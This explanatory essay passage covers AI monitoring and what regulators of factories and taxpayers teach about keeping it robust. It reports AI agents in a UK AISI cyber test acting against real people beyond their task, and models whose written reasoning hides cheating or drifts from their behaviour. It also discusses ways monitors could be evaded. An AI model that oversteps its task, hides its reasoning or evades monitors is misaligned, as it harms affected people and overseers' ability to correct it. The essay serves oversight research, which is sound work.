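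In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond anything their task required. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and was ready to resume most of its testing by 1 October. In the meantime it had restricted the agents' internet access, reconsidered how it designs such tests and introduced real-time monitoring. Unlike a later review of the logs, this gives staff a chance to stop an agent partway through a test.

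### Is monitoring getting harder?

All these results describe models as they were when tested, and two sets of findings from late 2026 suggest that later models will be harder to monitor.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined two abilities that could make a model's written reasoning less informative. The first is solving problems without writing anything down. The better a model is at this, the less of its thinking it needs to write where a monitor can read it. The researchers found that this ability improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes to the model's design. The second is controlling what its written reasoning looks like, which OpenAI had found to be a very limited ability in March. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase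 it.

OpenAI calls these imperfect proxies for monitorability, and a model with both abilities might still write honest and readable reasoning. Even so, the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that reinforcement learning did little damage, which was based on how well monitors performed on the models of the time. The later work measured abilities that could make monitors perform worse in future.

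UK AISI studied the trend from outside the companies in *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026). It drew on 25 interviews with experts in companies, government, universities and non-profit groups to work out what oversight of AI depends on. The institute examined five sources of evidence: a model's behaviour, its written reasoning, its internal activations, the way it stores memories, and training that encourages it to be honest. For each, it looked at which properties make the evidence useful and how those properties might degrade. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

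Since May, UK AISI has tested leading models before their release for the properties that make them monitorable. On 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. The accompanying post, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), uses the slightly more cautious "several". The finding concerns the conditions that monitors rely on. It does not show that a violation has got past a monitor, or how often models misbehave. But a monitor tested on last year's models may catch less on this year's.

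## What makes monitoring hold up when the monitored adapt?

If AI systems are becoming harder to monitor, better detection software is only part of the answer. Regulators have dealt for decades with factories and taxpayers that adapt to monitoring, and some of their most successful reforms changed who pays the monitor, who supplies the information, and what the penalty is for a missing reading, without involving better measuring equipment.

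### Who pays the auditor?

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must send the regulator an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits three times to measure air and water pollution. The state's High Court set up this system in 1996 with safeguards. Auditors must renew their certificates every two years, can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

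Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new system that ran for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely the two sets of readings matched. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned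 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited some plants still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 73% of these plants had chimney smoke with between 75% and 100% of the legal limit for particles. The engineers found only 19% in that range. They found 59% above the limit, whereas the auditors had reported 7%.

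Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from better firms joining. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors put 39% of plants just below the particle limit and the engineers found 14% there.

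About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system than in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of that difference, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

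The way the regulator punished violations probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits changed plants' behavior only where the plants had reason to fear the regulator's response.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much independence alone achieved. They think the parts depended on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee and still invent the readings, and without random assignment, an auditor known for leniency would still attract customers. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus, because the pollution auditors reported jumped when it began. The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits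 at $7,300, but warn that the engineers might have started colluding with auditors if the system had lasted longer.

Much the same conflict of interest arises with AI, because a company that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer a lenient checker, whatever the model is like. But a monitor for AI needs more than financial independence. If it uses the same underlying model as the agent, the two may share blind spots even if different organisations run them. The satellite that exposed the gaps around American air monitors and the road tests that exposed Volkswagen used different methods from the official checks, and were also run by different people.

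The practical case against relying on outside checkers is that they need access the company controls, and few people have the skills. A deeper problem is that nobody has a way to measure whether an AI agent has been honest about its work that is as settled as the standard method the engineers in Gujarat had for measuring smoke. If the auditor and the checker disagree, it may not be clear who is right.

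Known cases can help test a monitor. Duflo and colleagues cite a proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which the monitor's employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. Overseers could likewise add known violations to the records that an AI monitor reads. They would learn how many of those violations it finds, but not how well it finds kinds that nobody thought to add.

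### Information from someone with no reason to hide it

Taxpayers know more about their income than the tax office does. The tax office can learn more by auditing more people or by getting the information from somebody else. In Denmark, employers report wages and banks report interest directly to the tax authority, which compares these figures with what the taxpayer declares.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) measured how much difference this makes in a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

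According to the 2010 working paper, the audits found an evasion rate of 0.3% on income that third parties had reported and 37% on income that only the taxpayer had reported. Total evasion was only about 2% of income because third parties had reported about 95% of it. Both kinds of income were subject to the same country's tax laws and penalties, and many people had both.

Similarly, people who got a letter declared more self-reported income, but the letters had no effect on income reported by third parties. The tax office already had those figures, so the threat of an audit had little evasion left to deter.

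The researchers chose whom to audit at random, but they couldn't randomly decide which income came with a third-party report. Self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways, such as how much they need to spend on deductible expenses. Even a thorough audit may also miss income that a builder takes in cash and doesn't record, so the true evasion rate for self-reported income is probably higher than 37%.

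Third-party reporting fails if the third party gains from hiding the same thing. Employers usually want to report wages because deducting them lowers their own tax bill. But if an employer and a worker agree on cash payments, neither reports anything. Third-party reporting also creates work for every employer and bank, and gives the state a detailed record of the lives of people who would never have cheated.

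Other systems and people keep many records of what AI agents do. If a coding agent reports that it ran all the tests, the test server has its own record. A payment system records what an agent bought, and the customer knows whether the parcel arrived. Checking an agent's account against records like these doesn't depend on the agent fearing punishment or require anyone to work out what the agent intended.

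Checking an agent's claims with a third party only works if the claims leave a trace outside the agent's control. A server's records can show that tests ran, but not that the tests were good. If the agent has permission to edit those records, they are no longer independent evidence. And if the third party is another AI agent, perhaps a copy of the first, it may make the same errors or let the same problems pass.

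### Making a missing reading expensive

Every monitor breaks down sometimes. If nothing happens when it does, people who would rather not be monitored have a reason to let it break down more often. American air monitors can miss many readings without penalty, and some have lost data just when officials expected bad air.

Congress authorised the US Acid Rain Program in 1990, and EPA's *Acid Rain Program* (1995) dates the first final rules to January 1993. Each power station needs an allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emits. Allowances can be bought and sold, so every recorded ton costs money. Instruments in the chimney measure the emissions continuously.

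When a reading is missing or invalid, the power station must fill the gap with an estimate set by rule. According to EPA (2021), a station that rarely has gaps fills a short one with the average of the valid hours on either side. The estimates rise as gaps grow longer or more frequent, until the station may have to report the maximum it could emit, even if it was running at half power.

Suppose a station emits 100 kilograms of sulphur dioxide an hour with its filters on and 1,000 with them off, and running the filters is expensive. The station switches off the filters and the monitor for ten hours. If the regulator filled the gap with the average of the surrounding hours, the record would show 1,000 kilograms when the station had emitted 10,000. If the regulator instead used a maximum value of 1,200 kilograms an hour, the record would show 12,000, and the station would have done better to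 leave the monitor on.

Missing data became rare. The EPA found that from 2015 to 2019, power stations measured 99.4% of about 181 million hourly values and filled in the other 0.6%. About 42% of the filled-in values came from the methods most likely to overstate emissions, so the expensive part of the rule did apply in practice.

The rule doesn't cover a monitor that is running but gives false readings, so the programme also tests the instruments for accuracy. *Lessons learned about monitor performance from Acid Rain Program emissions data* reports that the instruments passed 98.1% of these tests between January 1995 and June 1996. Instruments that do well enough are tested less often, which gives a station another reason to maintain them, and 94.5% of the tests met that higher standard.

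Nobody tried the programme without the rule, so there is no way to tell how much of this record the rule explains. Power stations are also large businesses with their own engineers, while local agencies run the air monitors on tight budgets. Still, the rule creates the right incentive, and the results are consistent with it working. Its drawback is that an honest operator with a broken instrument sometimes pays for pollution that it never produced. The rule spares most honest operators by filling short, rare gaps with averages, but this leaves dishonest ones a little room to cheat.

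For AI, the equivalent would be to treat any unrecorded stretch of an agent's work as if the agent had done something wrong in it. An overseer could refuse to accept the work, or stop the job until somebody has looked into the gap. Stopping the job limits the damage even if the agent doesn't expect penalties or care about them. This policy also gives the company that runs the agent a financial reason to keep its logs working.

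However, the rule only works if somebody can see the gap. A chimney monitor is supposed to record a reading every hour, so a missing hour is obvious. An agent's commands are similar, since the computer either recorded them or didn't. But nobody knows how much reasoning a model should have written down, so if it works something out without writing it, the text just looks short. Penalising short reasoning might only produce longer reasoning with no more information.

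### Known odds and unknown dates

In Gujarat, everyone involved in the new system knew that the engineers would repeat 20% of the readings, but nobody knew which ones. The theory of inspections recommends this arrangement. As the earlier calculation showed, random checks can deter an agent completely, while the same number of checks on known dates would deter it only on those dates.

Inspections are hard to keep unpredictable because the people being inspected often have friends among those who plan them. *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) cites a 1959 study of managers who were ordered to carry out surprise inspections but first telephoned the department heads to tell them the time, starting point and route. In the Chinese phone factory that Bernstein studied, everybody could see managers coming because the floor was open and managers wore hats of a different colour. Some supervisors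 treated keeping a lookout as part of their job and described it with a Chinese expression for the person who watches for the police during a crime.

Feedback matters as much as timing. Tesla's drivers got feedback within seconds, whereas a monitor that reports its findings later, or only as totals, gives people much less to learn from. The evidence is indirect, since none of the studies of drivers or auditors varied feedback alone.

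Restricting feedback makes it harder for people to comply even when they are trying to. A taxpayer who never hears about a mistake will repeat it. Restricting feedback can also conflict with blocking, because an agent whose action is blocked learns that somebody noticed. Overseers can quietly log minor violations and review them later, but they have to block a violation that would cause serious damage.

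Secrecy also protects bad monitors. Researchers had to watch Autopilot at work to discover that it often reminded drivers to hold the wheel when they already had a hand on it. If the rules, alarms and results are all confidential, nobody outside can show that a monitor is unfair, easily fooled or hardly ever switched on. The organisation that runs it can cite security as a reason for not disclosing its failures.

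This objection is strong, but it applies to some secrets more than others. The regulator in Gujarat could publish the odds of a check without weakening it, and the same is true of the standard people have to meet, the monitor's error rate and the way to appeal. The dates of checks and the choice of cases need to stay secret, at least until the checks are done. Independent reviewers can examine in confidence whatever isn't published, which makes their independence more important.

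An AI agent may not fear being caught, so random checks might not deter it. They would still be useful because evasion, whether planned or picked up in training, depends on some difference between watched and unwatched work. If overseers randomly choose which finished jobs to examine, the agent has no such difference to use while it is working. Random selection is also easy for software, which has no personal ties that might lead it to tip anyone off. However, a model may recognise a monitor that works the same way each time, and developers could reveal how it works by publishing the details in text that later models train on.

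### Keeping one measure out of training

When Duflo and colleagues sent engineers to plants under the old system, they didn't tell the auditors that such visits were possible. They also kept the results from the regulator and didn't use them to set anyone's pay. So the auditors had no reason to adapt to these checks, which gave a fair picture of what auditors normally did.

Bernstein's factory had a measure of the opposite kind, a whiteboard in front of each production line that showed the line's hourly output next to the target. One of the researchers working on the line noticed that the figures were always perfect, because a worker wrote down 240 at about the right time whatever the line had made. When she asked, another worker explained that managers came over to complain if the figure missed the target, and that the line always made enough by the end of the day. The factory's computers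 counted the devices separately, and those figures varied.

When Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning, the reasoning similarly came to look better than the model's behaviour. The natural precaution is to leave at least one source of evidence out of the scores used to train the model. Developers can still read that evidence to decide whether something has gone wrong.

Penalising a model for reasoning that shows a plan to cheat is the quickest way to hide the problem, and sometimes might also fix it. Developers who give up this option have to find out why the model cheats and change the task, the data or the scoring of results. That takes longer, and a competitor may not bother to do it.

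The precaution may also be incomplete, because other pressures can still shape the signal. The same weights produce a model's reasoning and its final answers, so training the answers to look harmless could change the reasoning too. Developers also often train new models on text from older ones, which can pass on habits. A company can even put pressure on the reasoning without including it in a score, if it trains several versions of a model, reads their reasoning, and releases the one whose reasoning looks best. This pressure is much weaker than direct training, since it involves a few choices between versions instead of millions of adjustments, but it grows each time the company repeats the process.

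So this feature is a matter of degree, but it is still worth having. Direct pressure did visible damage in Google's case, and a measure that training slightly affects is better than one that training has optimised.

### Comparing the five

The features that help monitoring hold up differ in how good the evidence for them is and in whether they depend on the agent expecting to lose something if caught. The second difference matters more for AI than for factories or taxpayers.

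| Feature | Best evidence | Main cost | Must the AI agent fear a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checker | Randomised experiment with 473 plants, as part of a package | Fees, and access to confidential material | No |
| Information from third parties | Random audits of Danish taxpayers | Work for the third parties, and less privacy | No |
| Costly gaps | Long record at US power stations, with no comparison group | Honest faults cost money | No, if a gap stops the job |
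| Unpredictable checks, little feedback | Theory, and the Gujarat package | Honest mistakes last longer, and bad monitors escape criticism | Only for deterrence |
| A measure kept out of training | One accidental training run, and parallels with people | Developers lose a quick fix | No |

Information from third parties seems the most worthwhile feature where it is available. The difference it made in Denmark is very large, and the idea behind it doesn't depend on how people think. Keeping a measure out of training has the least evidence behind it, but it is the only feature whose evidence comes from an AI system, and it is easy to try. The features also cover each other's weaknesses. Gaps in monitoring matter less when a third party has a record, and secret checks are easier to trust when an independent body runs them.

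### What closer watching cost a phone factory

This doesn't mean that more monitoring is always better. The factory with the whiteboards was then the world's second-largest maker of mobile phones, and its managers believed in making everything visible. Bernstein arranged for three students who had grown up in China to take ordinary jobs there for a month. Only three senior managers knew who they were.

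The other workers soon taught the students faster ways to do their tasks, and told them to go back to the official method whenever a manager or customer came near. One student estimated that a shortcut for putting on barcode stickers was at least four times as fast. Lines also had more people than the rules allowed, and the extra ones were sent away when important visitors arrived. The workers earned a flat rate for each shift, so they weren't doing this for money. They said it kept production moving, and that explaining a better method to managers was more trouble than hiding it.

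The workers were evading surveillance, but much of what they hid was good for the company. Bernstein noticed that production lines slowed down when managers were watching.

Bernstein had planned to make the work even more visible in the second part of the study, but a worker remarked that the line could be much more productive with curtains all around it, so he tried that instead. For five months, two randomly chosen production lines worked behind curtains, on both the day and night shifts, while 14 others stayed open. Managers could still walk in, and the computers still counted every device and defect.

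Output behind the curtains rose 11%, from about 216 to 240 defect-free devices an hour, while output on the other lines stayed at around 218. Bernstein describes the gain as up to 10–15%, but his hour-by-hour analysis, which adjusts for differences between lines and days, gives about 7%. Night-shift workers also improved, though they thought the curtains were for something the day shift was doing, so the attention that comes with being in an experiment probably doesn't explain the result.

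The workers attributed the gain about equally to solving small problems on the spot, trying out new ideas, and no longer wasting time on interruptions and pretence. They learned each other's jobs and moved to wherever work was piling up. They also asked for a large screen inside the curtain that showed the line's true output, while the whiteboard with the smoothed figures moved outside.

Two lines in one factory are a small sample, and Bernstein couldn't take the curtains down again to see whether output fell, because the busy season had arrived. He measured output but not how the workers felt, so the study leaves out other harms of constant observation, such as stress. It also doesn't show that people work best with no monitoring, because the company kept measuring what they produced after it stopped watching how they worked.

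An AI system could have a similar problem, though some of the causes don't seem to apply. A model doesn't lose concentration when somebody reads its log, and it has no reason to be embarrassed about correcting a manager. But a monitor that flags every departure from the expected method would push an agent towards slow, approved steps, especially if the flags affected its training. The agent could also learn to present its work as more conventional than it was, as the phone workers did.

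The factory's solution is harder to copy with AI agents. A test can show whether a phone works, so managers lost little by not seeing how the workers made it. But a computer program can pass its tests and still contain a security flaw, and the way the agent wrote it may be the only clue. It therefore seems safer to keep watching how AI agents work, but to ask about an unusual method before penalizing it.

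Monitoring an AI agent also means monitoring the people who work with it. A complete record of a coding agent's work includes its users' instructions, half-finished ideas and mistakes. If employees expect managers to read all that, some will probably do what the phone workers did and move the awkward parts of their work somewhere nobody is looking, possibly to an AI tool the company doesn't monitor.
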